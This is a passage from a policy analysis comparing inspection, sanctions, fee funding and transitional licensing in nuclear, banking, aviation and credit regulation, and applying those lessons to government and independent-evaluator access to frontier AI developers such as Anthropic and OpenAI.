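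Both banks had to rebuild systems, which takes years even when managers are willing, but neither had shut out its examiners. A firm that refuses an inspector can usually comply the same day, so a regulator can impose a harsher sanction for refusal and expect the sanction to be short. This works less well for partial obstruction, such as handing over records late or incomplete, because the two sides may disagree about whether the firm has complied.

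### Choosing a sanction for refused access

The table compares the main alternatives to revocation.

| Sanction | Speed | Harm to bystanders | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Can take effect in hours or days | High if customers have no other supplier | Easy in law, though restarting may take time |
| Growth limit | Starts at once, but the cost builds slowly | Low for existing customers | Easy, but the firm doesn't recover lost growth |
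| Daily fine | Builds from the first day, though appeals can delay payment | Low | Easy, since the government can return the money |
| Removal of managers | Slow if the managers contest it | Low, unless they are hard to replace | Poor for the people removed |
| Loss of deposit insurance | Months, because of notice and a hearing | High, since it may cause a run | Poor once depositors have left |

A daily fine is the natural first response when a firm refuses, because it does little harm to bystanders and stops when the firm complies. The fine must exceed what the firm gains by refusing, which a legislature can't know in advance. Setting it as a share of revenue and raising it each week would partly solve this.

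If a firm can easily afford a fine, limiting its growth is a good next step. The FAA's limit on Boeing's production had more force because the company badly wanted to build more planes. But a growth limit doesn't address a danger that already exists at the firm, so the regulator also needs a suspension power it can use immediately.

Threatening to remove managers may deter them more than fining the company, an effect the game doesn't include. The people who decide to keep an inspector waiting rarely pay the company's fines themselves, and they may care more about their own jobs. The statute should name the executive responsible for access so that the regulator doesn't have to prove who gave the order.

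### A million dollars a day

A fine large enough to deter firms in one industry may not deter firms in another. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $185 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would cap fines for most breaches at $1 million a day per violation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. That is roughly half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, and at that rate a year of fines for refusing access would total about two days' revenue.

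A large reactor that sells 24,000 megawatt-hours a day at $40 each takes in about $960,000. The NRC's maximum daily fine of $372,240 would be nearly two-fifths of that. To take the same share of Anthropic's revenue, a fine would have to exceed $70 million a day.

A fine would burden a developer with high costs more than the fine's share of revenue suggests, because the developer has less profit to pay it from. A regulator might also fine a developer for several violations at once. But it would have to defend in court how it counted them, and a developer with something serious to hide might still prefer to pay.

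An order to stop using a model would cost far more. If one model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, and half of that model's customers switched to the company's older models at the same prices, Anthropic would still lose about $46 million a day. If the order also covered use inside the company, it could slow research and programming that depend on the model.

Many customers could move to another developer's model more easily than a city could replace a power plant, which reduces H. Other customers have built their products around one model and would need time to switch. The regulator could make a revocation order easier to carry out by requiring developers to keep an older model ready and to test in advance whether customers can switch to it.

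The AI equivalent of an asset cap would be a ban on releasing new models until the developer admits inspectors. Existing customers would lose nothing. Wells Fargo survived seven years without growing, but an AI developer might lose important customers within months if its rivals kept releasing better models. If the inspectors feared a model that the company was already using internally, the ban would not be enough and they would need the stop order.

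### When the government is a customer

The threat of a stop order is less credible when the government uses the developer's models, because the order would interrupt the government's own work. If a defense agency plans operations with a model, or a benefits agency processes claims with it, officials there will press the regulator to wait. The developer knows this and can lower its estimate of the probability of a stop order, even if no one has promised it protection. It might seek government contracts partly for that reason.

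As a customer, the government can also threaten to stop buying, which is a milder sanction than revocation. But an agency that can't do without the model can't make that threat credibly either. Purchasing officials may also use the threat in disputes unrelated to inspection, which would make the developer less willing to treat access as an ordinary legal duty.

A drafter can reduce the problem by including sanctions that don't interrupt service, such as revenue-based fines and a ban on new releases. The statute can also let the regulator exempt specific government uses from a stop order, with the same safeguards as exemptions for essential drugs. The agency that uses the model should be able to explain what it would lose, but it should have no veto.

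Exemptions alone would leave the government as dependent on the developer as before. Having someone else run the model, as Congress allowed for reactors, would require the model's files, enough computing power and people who know how to operate it, much of which the developer controls. It is simpler to require agencies to keep a second supplier for essential work and practice switching to it. An agency that has already used the alternative for a week has less reason to ask the regulator not to revoke.

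## Charging licensees for their own inspection

Two resident inspectors at an American nuclear plant cost roughly $1 million a year, which the plant's owner pays. Congress funds the FAA's inspectors in Boeing's factories, so Boeing pays nothing for them. The funding method affects how many inspectors an agency can keep, who can cut their number and which firms struggle to pay.

| Agency | What determines a firm's bill | Who controls the agency's spending |
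|---|---|---|
| NRC | Hours of work on the firm, plus an annual fee | Congress |
| OCC | The bank's assets and condition | The Comptroller |
| FDIC | The bank's size and its risk to the insurance fund | The FDIC's board |
| FAA | No bill for routine inspection | Congress |
| FDA | Applications, products and factories | Congress |

Fees don't necessarily make an agency independent of Congress. The NRC needs an appropriation before it can spend, whereas the OCC doesn't, so the OCC's examiners keep working during a government shutdown.

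### The bill for two resident inspectors

Under Part 170 of its rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges reactor owners by the hour for work on their own plants, such as inspections and license reviews. Under Part 171, it charges them an annual fee toward the rest of the agency's costs, including research. The agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) projects $188.2 million from service fees, which are mostly hourly, and $630.6 million from annual fees. For each of the 95 operating reactors, owners owe $5.554 million for the year, plus $325,000 per reactor toward the oversight of spent fuel storage and closed reactors.

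To set its hourly rate, the NRC divides $788.9 million in staff and overhead costs by the hours it expects employees to spend directly on regulatory work. It budgets for 1,582.1 such employees and expects 1,481 hours from each, after leave, training and general administration:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 × 1,481 hours) ≈ $337 an hour

About $154 of this covers the pay and benefits of the people doing the work. The rest goes to support staff and overhead. If two resident inspectors each work 1,481 hours and the NRC bills all of them, the owner pays:

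2 × 1,481 hours × $337 = $998,194 a year

The site's real bill is probably higher, because Part 170 fees have long covered all of a resident's time on duty, not only direct inspection. At 1,800 hours per resident, the total would be about $1.2 million, slightly more than a large reactor's revenue for one day.

This method protects the agency's income better than its staffing. The hourly rate that owners pay rose this year mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer employees doing direct work, largely through resignations.

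Hourly billing also gives each owner a reason to want fewer inspections. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff have proposed cutting 773 inspection hours a year at a typical site, which would be billed at about $260,000 at the rate of $337 an hour. The owner would save less than that, because a resident inspector who stays on duty still costs the same. Owners as a group would save even less unless Congress also cuts the NRC's budget, because the agency adds whatever it can't bill by the hour to the annual fees. The NRC gives lower expected hourly billing as one reason the annual fee rose by $235,000 this year.

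The annual fee is hardest on small plants, since an old 600-megawatt reactor owes as much as one twice its size. Congress has lowered fees for some other firms. Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour for certain work, and taxpayers cover $10.4 million that the NRC doesn't collect from small licensees, such as some users of radioactive materials.

### Charging banks by size and risk

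Part 8 of the OCC's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), requires national banks and federal savings associations to pay an assessment every six months. The amount depends mainly on the bank's assets, not on how long examiners stay, and the rate falls as the bank grows. A small bank therefore pays far less than a large one in dollars but more per dollar of assets.

The OCC charges banks more when they need closer supervision. Under its *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*, a bank rated 3 on the five-point scale pays a 50 percent surcharge, and one rated 4 or 5 pays 100 percent. The surcharge brings in money when the agency needs more examiners, but it also gives the bank another reason to fight a downgrade. The OCC calculates the surcharge on the general assessment using only the first $250 billion of a bank's assets, so it is relatively light for the largest banks.

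Assessments bring the OCC more than $1 billion a year, but its rates are falling. In September 2025 it cut them by 30 percent on assets up to $40 billion and by 22 percent on assets above that, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The OCC (2025) kept those rates for 2026 and will cut them by another 25 percent on January 1, 2027. Together, the cuts reduce rates by 47.5 percent on the first $40 billion and 41.5 percent above it. The hourly fee for special examinations will have fallen from $176 to $131.

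The OCC attributes the latest cut to greater efficiency and a surplus larger than it needed. Banks shouldn't have to finance a reserve that keeps growing, but a fee-funded agency needs some reserve because a banking crisis can reduce its income just when it needs more examiners.

The FDIC gets its money from insurance premiums, which it charges on a bank's assets minus its tangible equity (roughly the shareholders' own money). Under rates that took effect in January 2023, a large bank paid between 2.5 and 42 cents a year for every $100 of that base, depending on its risk. Premiums brought in roughly $13 billion in 2024, while the FDIC's operating budget was under $3 billion, because most of the money is meant to cover bank failures.

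The FDIC can therefore pay for more examiners without asking Congress. But the method suits only a regulator that bears the losses. An agency that doesn't insure AI accidents, for example, would have no claims record to base a developer's premium on.

### Public money and product fees

The FAA depends on annual appropriations, funded largely by taxes on airline tickets and fuel. Congress provided about $1.7 billion for the agency's safety work in fiscal 2024. Appropriations are the easiest funding method for small firms, because a small parts manufacturer doesn't have to worry about the cost of an FAA inspection.

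Appropriations are a less reliable source of funding for inspectors than fees from licensees. During the government shutdown that began in December 2018, the FAA sent many of its safety inspectors home, then recalled some of them in January. In normal times, the agency can add people at Boeing only if Congress provides the money or the agency moves them from other work. Appropriations also let Congress weaken an inspection program without changing the law that authorizes it, though they make elected officials responsible for the result.

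The FDA mixes the two approaches. Industry fees supply nearly half its budget, and appropriations the rest. In fiscal 2026, the fee for a new drug application requiring clinical data was about $4.7 million, although a small company can usually get the fee waived for its first application. Makers of generic drugs also pay an annual fee for each factory. Foreign factories pay $15,000 more than domestic ones because they cost more to inspect. If a factory doesn't pay, its drugs become illegal to sell, much as they do when it refuses an inspection.

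Congress must renew the main drug fees every five years. Before each renewal, FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for and the deadlines for reviewing applications. Companies can't refuse to pay, but they help set the agency's priorities. When Congress created the new-drug fees in 1992, it let FDA spend them on reviewing applications but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. FDA could therefore hire reviewers more easily than safety monitors. A drafter who wants fees to support resident inspectors should name inspection as a permitted use and set a minimum amount for it.

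### When a firm can choose its regulator

A regulator funded by fees may start to treat licensees as customers. Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, is the usual example. Its bank held a national charter, so the OCC supervised the bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. In March 2007 the bank became a federal savings institution, which put both the bank and its parent under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The switch moved a large source of fees from the OCC to the OTS.

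Countrywide said it wanted one regulator instead of two, which was reasonable, but it also expected lighter supervision. An internal briefing, later quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, described the OTS as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve in overseeing parent companies. The switch probably contributed little to Countrywide's losses, since the company had made most of its riskiest loans by then. But it shows that a bank could take its fees to another regulator without leaving the business.

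The OTS had good reason to want Countrywide, because it had to cover its costs with fees from a limited number of savings institutions, a few of them very large. Washington Mutual supplied as much as 15 percent of the agency's assessment revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC inspectors general. Losing that bank to another charter would have forced the OTS to cut staff or charge its other institutions more. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis and moved supervision of most of its savings institutions to the OCC.

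Defenders of fee funding reply that a compulsory fee differs from a payment to a hired auditor. A company that dislikes an auditor's report can hire someone else next year, but a reactor owner who dislikes the NRC's findings still owes the NRC its $5.554 million fee. The reply is good when one agency covers the whole industry.

It fails when the firm can choose among regulators, because the fee is compulsory only for as long as the firm stays. It is also weaker when a few firms supply much of the budget, even if they have no other domestic regulator to choose, since one of them might close, merge or move abroad. And if the agency can cut its own rates, it can compete on price. The OCC states that its 2027 rate reduction supports its efforts "to encourage new entrants to the federal banking system". That aim is legitimate if more competition helps customers, but it is awkward for an agency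 that must also discipline those banks.

Fees don't fully explain lax supervision. The FDIC collected premiums from banks whichever charter they held, yet it was slow to challenge Washington Mutual's rating. The FAA was lax with Boeing even though it collected no inspection fees from the company. An agency funded by taxpayers can still depend on a company for information or fear the political consequences of punishing it.

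A drafter can remove much of the financial temptation by basing the fee on the activity, so that a firm pays the same whichever agency supervises it. The law can also stop firms from changing regulators to escape discipline. Since 2010, a bank under a serious enforcement order has generally been unable to switch between national and state charters unless its regulators agree on a plan to fix the problem.

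A regulator has less reason to court any one firm if it divides a fixed budget among its licensees than if it charges them a fixed rate on assets. An agency that charges a rate on assets loses revenue when a large bank leaves. The NRC divides its budget among its licensees, so when a reactor closes, the others pay more and may object.

### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has adopted this method for frontier AI. Section 1428 of its General Business Law, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the costs of administering the law. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) must charge the developers "in pro rata shares" for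 those costs, both direct and indirect.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives no dollar amount and doesn't define "pro rata". Equal shares would be simple, but a developer just above the revenue threshold of $500 million a year would pay as much as one earning a hundred times more. Shares based on revenue would be easier on smaller developers, though the state would have to decide whether to count a large technology company's income from other businesses. The office that administers the law can write rules to carry it out, and could use them to set the formula.

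That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The Act places it within the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) and has it report to the department's head. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described it as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" with a broad role in digital safety. The assessments may cover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so the state will have to separate that work from anything else DIGIT does. DFS itself already runs entirely on assessments from the firms it regulates.

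DIGIT is still small. In September, Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) that technology lawyer Marc Gilman would be its deputy director. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

A developer can't avoid the charge by moving its headquarters to another state, because the law covers models that operate even partly in New York. If one developer leaves the market, the state can divide the office's cost among the rest. But few companies share that cost, and they have a common interest in keeping the office small.

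The penalties for not paying are weak. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can levy an amount equal to the assessment owed, but it isn't clear whether the developer would then owe double or only the original amount. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the minimum revenue that brings a company under the rule. Section 1428 makes it unlawful to operate without paying, but it doesn't expressly let DIGIT order a developer to stop operating.

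The assessments won't pay for resident inspectors, because the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to admit any. If New York added that requirement to the Act, the existing clause would let DFS charge developers for the inspectors' salaries and overhead.

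## Bringing firms already in operation under a license

In 1979, the NRC could order the owners of working reactors to make room for inspectors because those owners already held licenses. When a company already has customers, staff and lawyers but has never needed a license, the legislature has to decide how to bring it under a new licensing law.

A legislature can bring existing firms under a license in four main ways. It can set a deadline and close any firm still unlicensed after it, or it can license every existing firm automatically. It can let firms trade on an interim permission while the regulator judges their applications. Or it can leave the unlicensed business legal and tax it until firms prefer the license.

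| Option | Case | Time taken | Firms that left | When access began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline with closure | US uranium enrichment plants, 1992 | Four years and four months | Neither of the two plants | About two and a half years before the new regulator took over |
| Automatic license | US airlines, 1938 | 13 months for most, under three years for all | Three of 23 applicants refused | Under the Act itself, with or without a certificate |
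| Interim permission | UK consumer credit firms, 2014 | More than three years | About a third of nearly 50,000 | Supervision from the first day, under lighter rules |
| Tax on the alternative | US state banks, 1865 | About two years | 263 closed and 934 converted, 1863–1870 | Only once a bank had a national charter |

### A deadline that binds the regulator too

A rule that closes any firm without a license by a set deadline is simple to write, and no firm operates unexamined after that date. But if the regulator does not finish its examinations in time, it must either close firms that did nothing wrong or postpone the deadline. Firms that expect a postponement have less reason to prepare.

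The US government avoided this problem at two uranium enrichment plants, near Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, which the Department of Energy (DOE) owned and regulated. In October 1992 a law created a government corporation to run them and gave the NRC two years to write safety standards. The NRC issued them in September 1994 (Taylor 1996, *Status of Certification of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation's Gaseous Diffusion Plants*). The plants would need an NRC certificate to keep operating, but the NRC planned to take over from DOE only after completing the first certification. DOE remained in charge until then, so a slow decision could not shut a plant.

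The NRC issued the certificates in November 1996, after denying petitions to review them, and began regulating the plants on March 3, 1997. The gap of about 14 weeks gave the plants time to adjust to the new requirements. NRC (2003) announced that it had recertified both plants.

Resident inspectors began working at the plants long before the plants received their certificates. In September 1994, NRC (1994) announced that a senior resident inspector was already working at each plant, under an agreement with DOE that allowed up to three resident inspectors per site. They couldn't enforce NRC rules yet. They studied how the plants ran and gathered information for applying the new standards.

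Callan (1997), in *Lessons Learned Concerning the Certification of the Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, wrote that placing inspectors at the plants early had "proved extremely beneficial" in showing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the plants' current condition. Callan was the NRC's top staff official, so this is the agency's view of its own work. The claim is still plausible, because the same memo urged future reviewers to check early whether a plant's equipment matched its safety documents, which is hard to do from an office.

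eCFR's *§ 76.121 Inspections* largely repeats the reactor rule on residents' offices and access. The NRC gained authority over the plants only in March 1997, however, and before that its inspectors were there because DOE had agreed. A private company could have refused. The case is therefore better evidence of what early inspectors can learn than of how private firms would receive them.

### Automatic certificates for airlines

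Automatic licensing, often called *grandfathering*, is quick and gives existing firms few grounds to sue. The U.S. *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) required every airline to hold a certificate from a new federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Authority. Existing airlines could keep flying their routes for 120 days, and those that applied within that time could continue until the agency decided on their applications.

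A new airline had to prove that it was fit to operate and that the public needed its service. An existing airline had to prove only that it had flown continuously since May 14, 1938, and the agency then had to certify it unless its service had been "inadequate and inefficient". The agency had decided 17 of 23 applications by the end of July 1939, and its successor decided the last in March 1941. One of the three applicants refused was a freight company, not an airline. The Civil Aeronautics Journal (1940) recorded the refusal of another, Condor Air Lines, a financially weak California carrier that had interrupted its service.

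Congress gave up a lot for this speed. The certificates had no expiry date, and the agency could revoke one only for an intentional violation, after a hearing, and only if the airline then disobeyed an order to comply. An airline that might have failed a proper examination in 1938 thus got a certificate that was hard to revoke. The agency also protected these airlines by letting no new airline compete with them on equal terms for most of the next 40 years.

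Congress handled access better. The Act gave the agency access "at all times" to the property and records of "any carrier", whether or not it had a certificate, so an airline couldn't keep inspectors out by arguing that its application was still pending.

### Interim permission for British credit firms

Interim permission lets firms keep trading while a regulator examines each one. On April 1, 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over the regulation of consumer credit, which includes lending, credit broking and debt management, from the Office of Fair Trading. A firm with an old license could register for interim permission for £150 as a sole trader or £350 as a company, according to the FCA's *Consumer credit quick guide*. Nearly 50,000 did. Each then had its own period to apply for full authorization, according to the FCA's *Consumer Credit* (2015).

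A firm that had not registered by March 31 could not legally continue operating, and trading without permission was a criminal offense. A strict deadline is reasonable when registration takes only a short form and a small fee.

The FCA supervised the interim firms from the first day, but Forster noted that they were exempt from some of the new rules until the FCA fully authorized them. Firms had to give borrowers their interim permission number before signing an agreement (UK government, 2016), though probably few borrowers knew what it meant.

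Most of the firms that left were never refused authorization. By the end of 2015, the FCA had turned down 40 applications, while firms had withdrawn 1,408, according to its *Consumer Credit Authorisations* (2016). Many more firms never applied. The FCA reported that 23,829 interim permissions had lapsed or been canceled by March 2016. Some of those firms became agents of authorized firms or applied later, but about a third of the firms due to apply did neither.

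Partington (2016) reported in *Over 1400 credit firms exit sector amid FCA crackdown* that more than 100 firms chose to leave debt management, a sector the FCA considered especially likely to harm consumers. Other firms that left may have been small, honest businesses that didn't think a full application was worth the cost. The totals don't separate the two groups.

The main weakness of interim permission is that the firms with the hardest cases, which most need judging, trade longest without a decision. The FCA took an average of 27 weeks to decide a full application in late 2015. But in July 2017, more than three years after the transfer, it was still considering some peer-to-peer lenders and commercial debt management firms, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA still considering “complex” P2P cases for authorisation* (2017). A drafter can limit this delay by requiring the regulator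 to assess the riskiest firms first and by making each interim permission expire unless the regulator publishes its reasons for extending it.

### Taxing state banks out of the note business

Congress created national bank charters in 1863, but state-chartered banks were slow to switch. According to the OCC, their reasons included higher capital requirements, limits on real estate lending and the prospect of tougher federal oversight. At the time, banks made loans by issuing their own paper notes, which circulated as money. An initial tax of at most 2 percent a year on state banks' notes only partly discouraged the banks from issuing them.

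In March 1865 Congress imposed a 10 percent tax on state bank notes that any bank paid out after July 1, 1866, and it later moved that date by a month. A bank that lent $100 in such notes for a year at 6 percent would earn $6 in interest and owe $10 in tax. The value of state notes in circulation fell from $143 million in 1865 to $4 million by 1867, according to Federal Reserve History's *National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864*.

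A tax is appealing because nobody has to order a firm to close, and owners can decide whether the license is worth having. But some state banks had no real choice. Jaremski (2013), in *State Banks and the National Banking Acts*, found that the capital requirements kept many of them from converting and that the note tax caused the large number of closures.

The tax also failed in the long run. State banks encouraged customers to pay by check, which the 10 percent tax on notes didn't cover, and by 1900 state banks outnumbered national banks, according to the OCC. Taxing one product gives firms a reason to offer a substitute, so a legislature should tax the activity it is worried about.

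Federal examiners could enter a bank only after it had taken a national charter, so the tax gave them no access to banks that refused to convert. Even national banks received little examination. In 1887 one examiner was responsible for 90 banks in seven states.

The Veazie Bank, chartered by Maine, paid the tax under protest and sued. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), it argued that this was a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. It also argued that Congress was destroying a right that Maine had granted. The Court rejected both arguments. It added that judges can't strike down a tax just because it is heavy, and that Congress could also restrict private notes to protect the national currency. Two justices dissented, warning that such a tax could wipe out the states' power to create banks. The currency argument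 would not apply to a tax on unlicensed firms in another industry, so that tax would need support from another federal power.

### What existing firms can argue in court

An existing firm's most natural objection is that its business was legal last year. *Veazie* didn't settle that objection, which has fared poorly in American courts. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had been practicing since 1876, several years before the state began to require a license. West Virginia exempted doctors who had practiced for ten years, but he had not practiced that long. The Court held that states could require qualifications if they suited the occupation and people could attain them with reasonable effort.

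Firms that have invested heavily can argue that they relied on the old law and that closing them takes their property. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking in an area where a brickyard already operated. The city did not have to compensate the owner, who put his loss at more than nine-tenths of the land's value. Courts today look more closely at an owner's reasonable expectations, so a sudden closure is riskier for the government than it was then. A transition period weakens the owner's case because it gives the firm time to comply or sell.

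Retroactivity is easier to avoid. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts presume that a new statute doesn't attach new legal consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. A law isn't retroactive just because it upsets someone's plans, so courts should uphold a requirement to hold a license for future operation, but probably not a fine for having operated without one before the law existed. The statute should say explicitly that inspectors may read records made before it took effect, since a firm might otherwise claim that they are off limits.

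Due process matters more once the firm has a license. The Court held in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) that a state must generally offer a hearing before taking away a driver's license, because the holder may need it to earn a living. For the same reason, an automatic license is hard to revoke. An interim permission is safer for the regulator if its terms state from the start when it ends, although a firm facing closure should get a prompt hearing.

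Firms also sue over which of them count as already operating. When Congress later offered automatic certificates to cargo airlines, the regulator refused one to DHL because it sent freight on other companies' airplanes. DHL challenged the refusal in *DHL Corporation v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (OpenJurist). The D.C. Circuit's *Civil Aeronautics Bd. v. Am. Air Transp., Inc* (1952) describes a rule that excused airlines without regular schedules from most economic regulation. More than 150 carriers eventually used such exemptions to start flying, and some of them also sued the regulator.

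A drafter should therefore define existing firms by what they do and choose a qualifying date that has already passed. The 1938 Act set its qualifying date at May 14, almost six weeks before the law passed, so nobody could start an airline just to qualify.

### Admit inspectors before deciding

Inspectors should have access to an existing firm as soon as it gets permission to keep operating while its license application is pending. Otherwise the regulator has to judge a working business from documents that the business wrote, and the firms with the most complicated applications operate longest without inspectors. The applicant also has a strong reason to cooperate while it waits for a decision. A law can instead delay its licensing requirement, as the proposed SAFE AI Act would by 18 months, but the delay is more useful if inspectors can work inside the firms during that time.

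The legal basis for inspecting an applicant is weaker when the firm is already operating, because it can avoid inspection only by closing, whereas a new business can withdraw its application. A drafter therefore shouldn't treat the application as consent, and access before licensing needs the same limits on place and subject as access under a full license. Confidentiality rules should also apply from the first visit and continue to protect firms the regulator later refuses to license.

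Early access on this scale suits an industry with a few large firms. No regulator could have put inspectors in 50,000 British credit businesses. A regulator facing that many firms should start with those that could do the most harm.

For a small industry, the rule could read: "A firm operating on the qualifying date may continue if it applies within 120 days and admits inspectors from the day it applies. This permission ends when the regulator decides the application, or after 18 months unless the regulator extends it and publishes its reasons. The regulator may suspend the permission at once, subject to a prompt hearing, if the firm refuses access or inspectors find an immediate danger."

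## What access governments and auditors already have to AI developers

Since October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have worked in Anthropic's offices at the company's invitation, with access much like an employee's. No American law gives a government official similar standing access to a frontier AI developer.

Governments and auditors get access to AI developers through voluntary promises, contracts or statutes. The closest access comes from arrangements that the developer can end. Statutes are the hardest for a developer to escape, but they mostly entitle governments to documents.

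| Arrangement | Who can end it | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|
| Government preview of new models | The developer, by not taking part, or the president, by revoking the order | The government, which keeps its tests and terms secret |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Each company, since the auditors report to its board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, since no law requires the arrangement | Anthropic can redact a report but can't veto it |
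| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to its contracts | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

### Thirty days with the model

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, the government measures a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the two sides choose together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, while the industry wanted about two weeks, according to Built In's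 *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

The order offers the government access to the model but doesn't mention the company's training records, employees or premises. The 30 days also depend on a planned release, so the government's testers may never see a model that the developer keeps for its own use. They may also never see one that is dangerous for reasons other than hacking.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, so it doesn't stop officials from using powers they hold under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the framework as voluntary in form but warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow its terms.

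Outsiders can't judge those terms. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would show it only to companies that might take part. The government's own AI specialists may not be very independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

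In September, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text left open whether to turn the promises into law.

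Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October by telling developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December it agreed on dates with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
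- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, show it very little for a year and still meet the deadline.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic went further than the accord required. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the examiners who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and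 whatever evidence they can.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. The public therefore sees more of METR's findings than of bank examiners' reports, which usually stay secret.

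METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could have accelerated other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still can't check the reasoning, which matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

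Legislators couldn't see the evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined on December 4. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that the need to keep commercial secrets out of print did not justify withholding them from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Unlike the national bank law, an agreement between Anthropic and METR preserves no right of inquiry for a legislature.

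SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September, before METR's team moved in, that METR lacked the independence and staff to restrain the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's announcement does set standards for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

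Social ties are a problem for government inspectors too, as the NRC's rules for its resident inspectors show. The objection about revocation is harder to answer. Anthropic would embarrass itself by revoking METR's access after such a public promise, but it wouldn't lose permission to do anything. METR can't fine the company or order it to fix a fault, so its influence depends on what it can publish and whether anyone with more power reads it.

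In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. Each assessor also works within an agreed scope and may need OpenAI's permission to follow a problem beyond it, whereas a resident inspector at a reactor can walk into the next room without asking.

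METR now has people at, or agreements with, two of the leading developers, which may give it a better basis for comparing them than any government has. It also has to stay on good terms with both companies to keep that access.

### What developers must show by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most compute-intensive models, if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, which the federal preview could miss. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the Act gives its officials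 no right to enter a developer's offices to check what it reports.

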